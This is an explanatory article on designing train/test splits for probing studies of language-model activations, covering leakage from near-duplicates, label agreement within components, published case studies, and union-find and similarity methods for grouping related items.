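# Train/test splits for probing studies: keeping near-duplicates together and issue families balanced

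## What a probe's held-out score measures

A language model turns a text into activations, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of one) at each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations, while keeping the model's own weights fixed, to predict a label of the text, such as whether a statement is true, a sentence is grammatical, or a legal claim succeeds. When the probe predicts the right label for texts that were absent from its training, researchers count this as evidence that the activations carry information about the label. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study what individual layers do.

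The value of this evidence depends on how the dataset is split into training and test sets. Probing datasets often contain families of related items, such as paraphrases of one question, passages from one document, or fillings of one template. If members of a family appear in both sets, the probe can score well on test items just because they resemble training items. Keeping each family in one set avoids this overlap, but the families may be too few or too uneven in size to represent every subject area proportionally in both sets.

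### The probe and its score

Most probes are linear. An item is one row of the dataset: a text, its activation vector h and its label y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use the standard form, logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

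Here p is the predicted probability that the item is positive, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation vector commonly has thousands of entries, while the dataset may have a few hundred items. With that many weights, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training items, even a random one, so its score on those items is almost uninformative.

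Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct after a threshold, often p = 0.5, turns probabilities into labels. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three positive items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative items score 0.55 and 0.2. Five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is about 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.5 only three of the five predictions are correct. The two measures differ more when one label is rare. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run that had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answer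 was correct for 17% of activations on average, so a classifier that always predicted failure would reach 83% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is undefined when a test set has only one label, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare.

Researchers often divide the data three ways. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a scheme that uses the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to make choices such as the strength of the penalty, and the test set only to score the finished procedure. For a probe, the most important choice is often the layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical statements and tested them on other styles of writing. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when they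 picked the best layer for each style from the test results, and by 0.160 when they picked the layer from textbook items alone.

Small datasets can seldom spare a separate test set, and k-fold cross-validation is the usual way out. The researcher cuts the data into k parts, or folds, trains on all but one, scores the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn. For N items the estimated error is

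error = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ₖ(xᵢ))

The inner sum runs over the items i in fold k, and f₋ₖ is the probe trained without that fold. L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Each item gets one prediction from a probe that did not train on it. Baygin and colleagues warn against treating the k fold scores as k separate experiments, because the probes share most of their training data.

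### Four questions, four scores

A text can be new to a probe in several ways. If the training set contains a tenant's claim over a broken boiler, a test item might retell that dispute in other words (a new wording), describe a different dispute in the same standard form (a new case), describe a dispute in a form that no training item follows (a new template), or come from a field of law that the training set lacks (a new subject area). The same w and b can score differently on each kind of test item, and each score is correct only for that kind.

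Mishra and colleagues made nearly a full set of such measurements with medical probes. They took 500 facts from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles. They always kept both answers to a fact on the same side of the split. The figures are averages over four language models of two to eight billion parameters.

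| New in the test set | Mean AUROC | How the number came about |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, for facts mostly known from training | 0.755 patient, 0.723 colloquial, 0.704 clinical note | Textbook-style probes scored on all 500 facts, 400 of them training facts |
| Facts | 0.775 | The same probes on the 100 remaining facts, in textbook style |
| Facts and wording | 0.728 patient, 0.696 colloquial, 0.631 clinical note | The same 100 facts, with the best layer for each style |
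| Facts and medical specialty | 0.753 | Separate probes, each trained on 7 of 15 specialties |
| Facts and corpus | 0.561 | Textbook-style probes on Indian entrance-exam questions (MedMCQA), at a fixed layer |

The table compares one probe design across questions, but more than one thing can change between rows, so the difference between two rows doesn't isolate a single effect. For example, the specialty probes had their own baseline of 0.784, and a new specialty lowered the score by 0.031 from there. The last row is the closest to a test of a new template, though an unusual one. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the entrance-exam questions in the MedQA format, and the AUROC stayed at 0.559. They concluded by elimination that the problem was how the exam's writers construct its items, most plausibly the wrong answers. On a third corpus, the medical part of the MMLU benchmark, the same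 probes' AUROC fell by only 0.12.

The four kinds of novelty don't seem to have a fixed order of difficulty. In the medical data, a new specialty lowered performance less than a new style of writing. A change of task lowered performance considerably for Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose Llama probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of other types. The probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) still worked on grammatical phenomena outside their training data, though accuracy within a phenomenon was higher, by 14.0% on average in the sentence's critical region and by 6.64% in its final region.

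A study that tests a probe on "new wording" needs to define how the wording changed. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained an honesty direction on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and found an in-domain AUROC of at least 0.9997. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on held-out questions with substituted words, changed sentence structure or a round trip through machine translation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also tested on held-out TruthfulQA questions but reported a drop of 7.2%. Its paraphrases only added a short opening such as "Simply put" to the original answers, a far milder change. The two studies also used different models and labels, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

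A probe's held-out score measures different things depending on what the folds withhold. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a set of constructed stories in eight scenario types, and each fold withholds one type with all its narrative variants. For a second set, of real material, the folds are random. The first score therefore measures performance on new scenario types and the second measures performance on new items. Where the study pools predictions from both sets, the pooled score doesn't cleanly measure either. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports two scores for the same kind of probe, one on held-out tasks from familiar topics and one from leaving out each of 14 topics in turn. The probe beat a baseline that used only a text embedding in both settings, by a wider margin on the unfamiliar topics.

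### Rows and independent units

The research question also determines how much data there is. Baygin and colleagues distinguish stored rows from independent units, the things that must be new for the claim to hold. Their example is a set of 600 EEG epochs, short stretches of recorded brain activity, from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the dataset has 30 units, however finely the recordings are sliced. A random split of the 600 rows puts epochs from every person in both the training and test sets. Repeating it with fresh random splits makes the score more stable, but the score still doesn't measure performance on new people. A row-wise split is appropriate if the classifier will continue to be used on the same 30 people.

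How far the rows fall short of independence depends on how alike they are within a unit. For units of roughly equal size Baygin and colleagues give the approximation

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of rows, m the average number of rows per unit and ρ the correlation between rows of one unit. With N = 600, m = 20 and ρ = 0.6 the result is 48.4. As ρ approaches 1 it sinks to 30. Researchers rarely know ρ with any precision, so the count of units is the safer figure to reason from.

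Related rows also need to stay together when the margin of error is calculated. Mishra and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole facts, keeping each fact's two answers together, because resampling single rows would have made the intervals too narrow. Grouping changes little when nearly every group is a single row. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had 67 positive items about 63 different people, and resampling by person changed a 95% interval only from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

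### Three things called leakage

In machine learning, leakage broadly means any way a model benefits from information it should not have. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the word this way and treats contamination, the presence of a benchmark in a language model's training material, as a special case. For probes, it is useful to distinguish three senses of leakage because each has a different remedy.

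Split leakage occurs when related items fall on both sides of the probe's own train/test split. Baygin and colleagues list two forms, group leakage (correlated records from one source) and duplicate leakage (copies or altered versions of one record). Yen encountered split leakage in a dataset that stores two versions of every example under opposite labels, so a random split by row can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Researchers have full control over this kind of leakage because they can assign related items to the same side of the split.

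Pretraining contamination happens when the language model learns from the test material before any probe is trained. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines three levels: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds the case where the benchmark never leaked but its source documents did. This could easily happen with legal cases, since the model may well have read the published judgments behind them. No split of the probing dataset can undo pretraining contamination. The probe's score may be accurate and still reflect a remembered outcome rather than an assessment of the facts. Newly written cases help, although they can still rest on source material or a template that the model knows well.

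The third sense of leakage is wording that gives the label away. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a 400-item set that researchers use to test whether models recognise an evaluation. The evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in each prompt, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "write". Noël had kept identical prompts in one fold; without that rule the figure was 0.994. Grouping had little to remove because only five items were repeats, and no grouping of duplicates would remove the wording cue. Topic can also give the label away. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency lost 37.9% of their score on unfamiliar corpora, and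 the paper's tentative explanation is that they had relied on topic and language. The remedies are matched wording across labels and a text-only baseline. From here on, leakage without a qualifier means split leakage.

### A dataset of 240 cases

An invented dataset of 240 short legal cases illustrates these distinctions. Each case has a positive or negative label, which could record, for example, whether the claim succeeds. The cases fall into five issue families, or areas of law, and 40 components. A component is a set of related items that a split must keep together. Zheng and Xu (2026) describe such a set as an indivisible group in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*.

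| Issue family | Components | Items per component | Items | Labels within a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 15 | 6 | 90 | mixed |
| Injury | 12 | 5 | 60 | mixed |
| Employment | 8 | 5 | 40 | mixed |
| Privacy | 3 | 20, 5 and 5 | 30 | mixed |
| Tax | 2 | 12 and 8 | 20 | 12 all positive, 8 all negative |

For a claim about new cases from these five areas, the dataset has 40 units. With an average of six items per component and a correlation of 0.6, the approximation above gives an effective sample size of 60, though this is a rough estimate because the components differ in size. For a claim about new areas of law, the dataset has only five units. A researcher can withhold each family in turn and learn something from each trial, but five trials are weak evidence for a claim about law in general.

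The small families provide weaker evidence than their row counts suggest. Privacy has 30 items, but 20 of them belong to one component. Tax has 20 items in two components, and all the items in each component have the same label. A probe that can distinguish the two components by a party's name or a recurring phrase will get all 20 tax labels right without learning anything about tax law.

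## How near-duplicates on both sides of a split distort the score

A random split that trains on 80% of the rows would typically put nine or ten of the twelve positive tax cases in the training set and the other two or three in the test set. The probe could then label those test cases by detecting their component. A linear probe doesn't compare test items with stored training items, so it would have to detect the component through its weights.

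### How a probe carries a label from one relative to another

Near-duplicates share names, facts and phrases. The language model computes its activations from that shared text, so the activation vectors have much in common too. A simplified description of one vector, after subtracting the average over the dataset, is

h = c + t·s·u + e

Here c is the part that all items in a component share. The unit vector u is the direction that separates the labels, s is the strength of that signal, and t is +1 for a positive item and −1 for a negative one. The remainder e is specific to each item.

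With thousands of dimensions, the c vectors of different components tend to be nearly perpendicular. A linear function can take any 40 values at 40 linearly independent vectors. So for any pattern of labels on the 40 legal components, including one that has nothing to do with law, some choice of w produces it.

Ordinary training produces weights of this kind. For logistic regression with the loss summed over items and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the loss is smallest where

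w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

The sum runs over the training items. The factor yᵢ − pᵢ is positive for every positive item and negative for every negative one, so w consists of the positive activations added together minus the negative ones, with more weight on items that the probe fits badly. The score of a test item with activation h, leaving out the constant b, is then

w · h = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(hᵢ · h)

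The dot product hᵢ · h is large when training item i resembles the test item, so a near-duplicate in the training set adds a large term whose sign matches the duplicate's label.

The balance between real signal and recognition is easiest to see under a heavy penalty, where every pᵢ stays near 0.5 and all training items count about equally. If the labels are balanced, the test item's score in favour of its correct label is proportional to

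N·s² + ‖c‖²·(A − O) + noise

where N is the number of training items, A the number of the test item's relatives in training with the same label, and O the number with the opposite label. The first term comes from the label direction, to which every training item contributes. The second comes only from relatives. In a grouped split A and O are both zero, so the second term vanishes.

Suppose the component part is 20 times as large as the label part in squared length, and the probe trains on 192 of the 240 legal cases. The label term is then 192 in units of s². A held-out tax case from the component of twelve has on average 8.8 relatives in training, all sharing its label, and they add 176, nearly half of the evidence for the correct label. If the activations held no information about the label, the label term would be zero and the probe would still classify this case correctly.

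A weaker penalty tends to increase this distortion. The probe fits the items that the label direction explains, so their yᵢ − pᵢ shrinks towards zero. The remaining items then make up more of the sum, and the probe can reproduce their labels only from information specific to them or to their component.

### How often a test item has a relative in training

Suppose each row goes to training independently with probability p. A test item from a component of m items has m − 1 relatives, and all of them miss the training set with probability (1 − p)^(m − 1). The chance that at least one is in training is therefore

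1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

If each row goes into training independently with probability p = 0.8, the probability that a test item has at least one near-duplicate in training is 0.80 for pairs, 0.96 for triples and over 0.999 for components of six. A smaller training set helps little for components of six, where the probability is still 0.97 at p = 0.5. Five-fold cross-validation also has p = 0.8. Fixing the exact number of training rows changes these probabilities only slightly. With 192 of 240 rows in training, a test item's only partner is in training with probability 192/239, or 0.803.

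Averaging over all test items gives the expected leakage rate, the share of test items that have a member of their own component in training. For the 240 legal cases at p = 0.8, this rate is 0.999. A test case has no relative in training only if its whole component lands in the test set, which would happen to at least one component in about one random split in 125.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected four reasoning traces (written-out attempts at a solution) for nearly every one of 35,854 mathematics problems. When they randomly assigned 70% of the traces to training, 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace, close to the 97.3% that the formula gives for p = 0.7 and m = 4. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, report a leakage rate of 0.75 for a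 random split of their photographs of computer hardware. In the larger pool behind that benchmark, 70% of the near-duplicate groups hold just one image, but the large groups hold so many images that counting groups would make the problem look milder than counting images would.

The leakage rate measures how often a probe could use a relative. This can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the labels of the relatives and how much the probe relies on those relatives.

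### Relatives with the same label

The clearest measurement of this effect for language-model activations comes from ScientistQA, a benchmark that asks a model to choose between two scientists and includes several questions about the same person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors to predict whether the model's answer was right. One is a probe on middle-layer activations. The other removes influential words from the question and uses the resulting changes in the model's preference, together with a compressed form of some activations. They scored both detectors twice, once with all questions about a person on the same side of the split and once with questions assigned at random.

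| Model and question set | Activation probe: grouped, random | Word-removal detector: grouped, random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, facts known | 0.765, 0.904 | 0.908, 0.917 |
| Llama, all questions | 0.626, 0.808 | 0.794, 0.819 |
| Mistral, facts known | 0.681, 0.867 | 0.824, 0.846 |
| Mistral, all questions | 0.585, 0.788 | 0.739, 0.789 |
| Qwen, facts known | 0.713, 0.863 | 0.861, 0.887 |
| Qwen, all questions | 0.565, 0.783 | 0.720, 0.768 |

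All figures are AUROC. "Facts known" refers to questions for which a separate test showed the model had the necessary knowledge. The random split raised the activation probe's AUROC by 0.139 to 0.218 and the other detector's by 0.009 to 0.050.

The paper gives two grouped-split figures for the activation probe in the first row, 0.765 in its table and 0.730 in its text, both against 0.904 for the random split. The text is probably older than the table, because it describes the Mistral and Qwen comparisons as unfinished and the table includes them. The 0.730 figure also appears in the paper's main results, where the method is labeled a linear probe, but in the table it is labeled an MLP (a small neural network). The better baseline is 0.765 because, according to the table's note, the model, layer, preprocessing and probe stay fixed within each row. The inflation is then 13.9 points of AUROC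 instead of the 17.4 in the text.

Some of that difference may arise because the grouped figures come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from single held-out sets, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. But this change of protocol applies to both detectors, and one detector's score hardly changed, so it is unlikely to account for 14 points or more.

The random split also changes how the two methods compare. When all questions about a person stay on the same side of the split, the word-removal detector is ahead in all six rows. When questions are split at random, the activation probe overtakes it for Mistral on known facts (0.867 against 0.846) and for Qwen on all questions (0.783 against 0.768). A researcher who used only the random split could wrongly conclude that the activation probe is at least as good for people outside the training set.

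Two questions about one person may plausibly often have the same label, because a model with little information about a scientist will tend to fail on several questions about that scientist. These results don't establish how often this happens, but the activation probe's gap was wider on the full question set for every model, which fits this explanation. For Llama, missing knowledge accounts for 43% of errors on the full set and 15% of errors on the known facts.

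Lobandi and colleagues isolated label agreement more directly, though with a fine-tuned image classifier instead of a probe. They first kept all near-duplicates of the test images out of training and then put them back, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. With the same photographs and classifier, accuracy rose by 3.0 points when another model's labels served as the correct answers, but by less than 0.1 points when human labels did. Their explanation is that the training labels also came from a model, which tends to give near-duplicates the same label even when that label is wrong. A classifier that memorises the duplicate reproduces the mistake, which is scored as correct under the model-made test labels and as wrong under the human ones.

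For probes, the risk of a distorted score is greatest when an automatic labeller has labelled every item in a component. The labeller often repeats its errors across paraphrases, so with a row-wise split, a probe can score higher by learning those errors. Grouping removes this advantage, but the wrong labels stay in the test set.

### Relatives with opposite labels

The second term of the formula is negative when most of a test item's relatives have the opposite label, and the score can then fall below chance. The extreme case is contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the property of interest. Researchers often write them to keep topic and style from revealing the label, which is sensible, but each item's only relative then has the opposite label.

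Yen found split leakage in NQ-Swap, a paired dataset of questions with supporting passages. Each example has two versions, one with the original passage and one in which a different name or date of the same type replaces the answer, so that the passage contradicts what the model may remember. The probe, trained on 852 activations, has to tell the versions apart. Its accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when rows were split at random and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split.

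An accuracy of 0.244 is far too low to be bad luck in a balanced dataset of this size. Suppose 80% of the rows were in training and the 0.56 accuracy also holds for test rows whose partner is also in the test set. Accuracy on the test rows with a partner in training must then have been about 0.165, since 0.8 × 0.165 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.244. The probe matched these rows to their partners and gave them the partner's label about five times out of six.

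Reversing the predictions would turn 0.244 into 0.756, but this wouldn't make the probe useful. The reversed probe works only when the opposite version of the same text is in the training set. On new examples, its accuracy would be 0.44.

Opposite-label leakage can also hide a real signal by lowering the score moderately, which is harder to notice than a below-chance score. If the label signal outweighs the partner for some items, accuracy might end up at 0.6 or 0.7, and the researcher would report a mediocre probe even though the activations separate the labels well.

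Near-duplicates on both sides of a split also distort the choice of layer. Accuracy under a row-wise split depends both on how well a layer separates the labels and on how similar it makes the two versions of an example. A layer can look poor because the two versions are nearly identical there, and another can look good because they differ more for reasons unrelated to the label. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under a leaky split can't be used to select a layer.

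In that study, keeping pairs together corrected the score but did not make the layer choice reliable. The original row-wise procedure had selected layer 20. With pairs kept together, layer 20 still had higher accuracy than the last layer, 28 (0.88 versus 0.82), so a researcher choosing by grouped accuracy would still have preferred it. But when Yen applied the probes to a different task, distinguishing claims in which the model had restored a true year from claims in which it had copied an altered one, layer 20 reached an AUROC of only 0.63 and layer 28 reached 0.98. The grouped score measures performance on new NQ-Swap examples, and it was a poor guide to performance on this other task.

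### Balanced components can also push the score down

Opposite labels can distort the score even without pairs, because a surplus of one label in training always leaves a deficit of that label in testing. For example, a set of true and false statements about places might include ten about India, five true and five false. Suppose a random split puts eight of them in training. If all five true statements are among the eight, both test statements are false, and if only three are, both test statements are true.

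A probe that has learned only which label is more common among the Indian statements in training has an expected accuracy of 28%. Of the 45 ways to choose the two test statements, 25 give one true and one false. The training labels are then evenly split, so the probe guesses, with an expected accuracy of 50%. In the other 20 ways, both test statements have the label that is less common in training, so the probe gets both wrong.

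The formula for A and O covers this case as well. For a test item in a component of m items, k of which have its label, the expected value is

A − O = p(2k − m − 1)

For the Indian statements, k is 5 and m is 10, so the result at p = 0.8 is −0.8. It is the same for a contrast pair and for any other component with equal numbers of both labels, because leaving out the test item leaves one fewer relative with its label than with the opposite label. The effect is weaker and more variable in a component of ten, where the relatives' contributions mostly cancel, than in a pair, where the only relative has the opposite label.

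The same effect can occur across the whole dataset. If a researcher tests one item at a time from a balanced set of 240, the training set always contains 119 items with the test item's label and 120 with the other. A classifier that predicts the more common label will therefore be wrong every time. This imbalance matters little when the activations contain a real signal that the probe can detect, but when they are uninformative, it can push the probe's score somewhat below 50% in a small balanced dataset.

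A researcher can remove the lean among the Indian statements by putting all ten on one side of the split, or by putting exactly four true and four false ones in training. The second option leaves near-duplicates on both sides and tests new statements about familiar countries, so it doesn't support a claim about new countries. It is also impossible for pairs, because splitting a pair puts only one statement in training, and that statement is either true or false.

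### When grouping hardly changes the result

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides the best evidence that leakage can be harmless. Jia and Mu took correct step-by-step solutions by the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, corrupted one step, and had the model continue from there. Probes on the activations around the corrupted step predicted whether the model would ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer. Each question produced up to six corrupted versions in a mathematics dataset and up to 15 in two other datasets, so a row-wise split could put many near-duplicates on both sides. Even so, keeping each question's continuations in one fold changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every prediction task.

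Jia and Mu take this to confirm that the probes detect the model's behaviour instead of the identity of the question. The result supports that for their dataset, but the design also limited how much a probe could gain from recognising a question. The corruptions differ in kind and position, so continuations of the same question can have different labels. Jia and Mu also compressed 10,752 activation values to 128 before training, which retained about half of the variance at layer 22, so some of the information that distinguishes one question from another was probably lost.

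The same study had a much larger problem with its labels. When Jia and Mu replaced labels from a keyword rule with labels from a language-model judge, accuracy on the three-way task fell from 99.9% to 75.0%. They attribute the drop to an association between the old labels and the type of corruption. Grouping by question would not have exposed this association, because every type of corruption occurs with many questions.

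Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a mathematics trace ends in a correct answer. A leakage rate of 97.6% made almost no difference to the probe's AUROC. For the 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.8165 with traces split at random and 0.814 with problems kept together. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.8165 and 0.809.

Another result from the same probes did change with the split. Subhnil and colleagues compared failed traces in which some step made a correct answer practically unreachable with failed traces in which a correct answer stayed within reach until the end. They measured how often the probe mistook each kind for a success, adjusting for trace length, difficulty and other variables. For the smaller model, this error rate was higher for the first kind, by 0.085 under the random split and by 0.037 with problems kept together. They had decided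 in advance to count only a difference above 0.08 as an effect, so they would have reported one under the leaky random split but did not under the grouped split.

This result is a reason not to check for leakage only through the overall score, but it is a single case. The 95% intervals for the two estimates, 0.061 to 0.110 and 0.012 to 0.064, overlap slightly. For the larger model, the difference was 0.119 under the random split and 0.125 under the grouped split, so leakage didn't inflate it.

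### What makes the effect large or small

The comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the formula suggests which differences matter.

| Comparison | Items per component | Labels within a component | Components and probe inputs | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, layer 8 (Yen) | 2 | Always opposite | 426 components, thousands of inputs | Accuracy 0.244 | 0.56 |
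| ScientistQA, activation probe, Llama, facts known (Tong and colleagues) | 3.2 on average | Probably often the same | 335 components, thousands of inputs | AUROC 0.904 | 0.765 |
| ScientistQA, word-removal detector, same questions (Tong and colleagues) | 3.2 on average | Probably often the same | 335 components, 127 inputs | AUROC 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mathematics traces, smaller model (Subhnil and colleagues) | 4, rarely 8 | Probably often the same | 35,854 components, 5,120 inputs per step | AUROC 0.8165 | 0.814 |
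| Corrupted reasoning (Jia and Mu) | Up to 6 or 15 | Can differ | At least 133 components, 128 inputs | Within 2 points of grouped | Up to 87.5% accuracy |

Component size alone is a poor predictor of distortion. In the table, pairs show the most severe distortion and the largest components show almost none. Size determines how many relatives reach the training set, about p(m − 1) on average. Additional relatives mostly cancel each other out if their labels are evenly mixed, but if their labels agree, they give the probe more consistent examples to learn from, even after the leakage rate has reached its maximum.

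The direction of the effect depends on label agreement, so a researcher can calculate it from the labels before training. In a legal component of six with three positive and three negative cases, A − O is −0.8 for every case. If five cases are positive and one is negative, it is +2.4 for each positive case and −4.0 for the negative one. In the tax component of twelve, it is +8.8. A random split of the 240 cases would therefore inflate the probe's score on tax and might slightly lower it on an evenly mixed contract component, and neither error would be visible in the overall score.

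Probe capacity matters relative to the number of components. A linear probe with d inputs and a constant can assign arbitrary labels to at most d + 1 components in general position (no accidental alignments among their vectors). The two large distortions in the table come from probes with far more inputs than components. The word-removal detector has 127 inputs for 335 people, and Jia and Mu had 128 inputs for at least 133 questions, probably several hundred. With linear weights, neither could memorise an arbitrary label for every component. This can't be the full explanation, because Jia and Mu also tested a small neural network, which can memorise more than a linear probe, and grouping changed its accuracy just as little. The kind of input matters too. Most of the word-removal detector's inputs come from activations, but 47 describe how the model's preferences respond to missing words and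 may reveal little about who the question concerns.

Near-duplicates inflate the score less when the label signal is strong. In the ScientistQA results, the activation probe's gap between splits is smallest where the grouped AUROC is highest (0.139 at 0.765) and largest where it is lowest (0.218 at 0.565), with only one pair out of order in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a high score has less room to rise, and the six rows share models and questions. The pattern still agrees with the formula, in which the relatives' contribution is weighed against N·s². Layer 8 in the NQ-Swap data also fits, since its grouped accuracy was barely above chance and a single relative could therefore outweigh the label signal.

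The same term also depends on the number of training items. The mathematics probe trained on about 100,000 traces, of which only about two were relatives of a given validation trace. Even a modest signal shared by all the traces could outweigh those two. This may be why the probe's AUROC barely changed, even though the model almost certainly solves some problems more often than others. Probing datasets with a few hundred items don't have that protection, and a handful of large components can make up most of an issue family in datasets that small.

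## Building components from case, template and similarity relations

A grouped split keeps related texts together only if the researcher has identified how they are related. Two texts about one dispute may carry the same case number, follow the same template, or share most of their wording even though nothing in the dataset's records connects them. Each of these is a relation, a stated reason for keeping two items together. Leaving out a relation can put near-duplicates on both sides of the split, but combining several can join most of the dataset into a single component, which must then go entirely into either training or testing.

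### From relations to components

Each item is a node in a graph, and an edge joins any two items related by case, template or similarity. A component is a set of items that are all connected to each other, directly or through other items in the set, and have no edges to items outside it. An item with no edges is its own component.

Issue family should not be one of the relations. Using it as one would put each family in a single component, so each area of law could appear on only one side of the split.

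The usual algorithm for finding components is union-find. It gives each item a pointer to a parent, which at first is the item itself. Following the pointers from any item leads to a root, and two items belong to the same component exactly when they have the same root.

```
for each item i:
    parent[i] = i

function root(i):
    while parent[i] ≠ i:
        i = parent[i]
    return i

for each relation:
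    for each pair (i, j) that it relates:
        a = root(i)
        b = root(j)
        if a ≠ b:
            parent[b] = a

the component of item i is root(i)
```

Take six short legal texts, of which items 5 and 6 are similar enough in wording to count as near-duplicates.

| Item | Dispute | Template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiler | Letter |
| 2 | Boiler | Court summary |
| 3 | Deposit | Court summary |
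| 4 | Deposit | Interview |
| 5 | Fence | None |
| 6 | Hedge | None |

The algorithm processes four pairs:

| Pair | Relation | Roots found | Parents of items 1 to 6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 and 2 | Same dispute | 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 and 4 | Same dispute | 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 and 3 | Same template | 1 and 3 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 and 6 | Similar wording | 5 and 6 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 |

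The result is two components, one with items 1 to 4 and one with items 5 and 6. Items 1 and 4 concern different disputes and follow different templates, but the split must keep them together because items 2 and 3 connect them.

Processing the pairs in a different order may change the roots but not the components. For a relation such as "same case", the algorithm can link each item to the first item of its case instead of processing every pair. A document with 494 passages then needs 493 links, although it contains 121,771 pairs.

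### Measuring similarity of wording

Case numbers and template names usually come with the dataset, but the researcher has to measure similarity of wording. The simplest test is exact matching after normalisation. Zheng and Xu ignore capitalisation, replace punctuation with spaces and collapse repeated spaces before comparing texts. This finds copies that differ only in formatting, and it makes few false links except between very short texts that match by chance. However, it misses a copy if even one name has been changed.

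Comparing short word sequences is more tolerant of edits. If A and B are the sets of such sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "The tenant reported the broken boiler in March" contains six three-word sequences. Replacing "boiler" with "heater" changes three of them, so the two versions share three of nine distinct sequences, and their Jaccard similarity J is 0.33. Zheng and Xu use three-word sequences with a threshold of 0.85, and link very short texts only if they match exactly.

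One replaced word matters less in a longer text, but scattered edits still lower J quickly. If each word has an independent chance q of replacement, a sequence of n words survives with probability s = (1 − q)ⁿ, and J is roughly s/(2 − s). With five-word sequences, replacing 10% of the words lowers J to 0.42. A threshold of 0.8 misses a typical rewritten text once about 2.3% of its words have changed. J is also low when a long text quotes a short one in full. If a 500-word judgment contains an entire 50-word summary, J is only about 0.1, because most of the judgment's sequences don't occur in the summary.

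Comparing every pair is slow in large datasets, since 250,000 texts form about 31 billion pairs. MinHash reduces the work by giving each text a short signature. It puts all possible word sequences in a random order and records which of the text's sequences comes first. The probability that two texts have the same first sequence equals their Jaccard similarity, J. The share of agreements over 128 random orders therefore estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.035 when J is 0.8. An index then finds texts with similar signatures without checking every pair. A probing dataset of 240 items has only 28,680 pairs, so a researcher can calculate J exactly.

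Both methods tend to miss a thorough paraphrase. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector, can often detect one because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. However, different texts on the same topic also get similar vectors.

In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used MinHash and a sentence encoder to check a split of Reddit posts that already kept known relatives together. Using five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.8, MinHash matched 83 of 22,380 test posts to a training post. The encoder, with a cosine threshold of 0.90, matched 174, including 94 that MinHash had not matched. The closest matches were reposts that began with the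 same long passage and then diverged. The median test post had a cosine of 0.74 with its nearest original training post, so a threshold of 0.74 would have matched half of the test set. Most of those matches would presumably have been posts by different people about similar problems.

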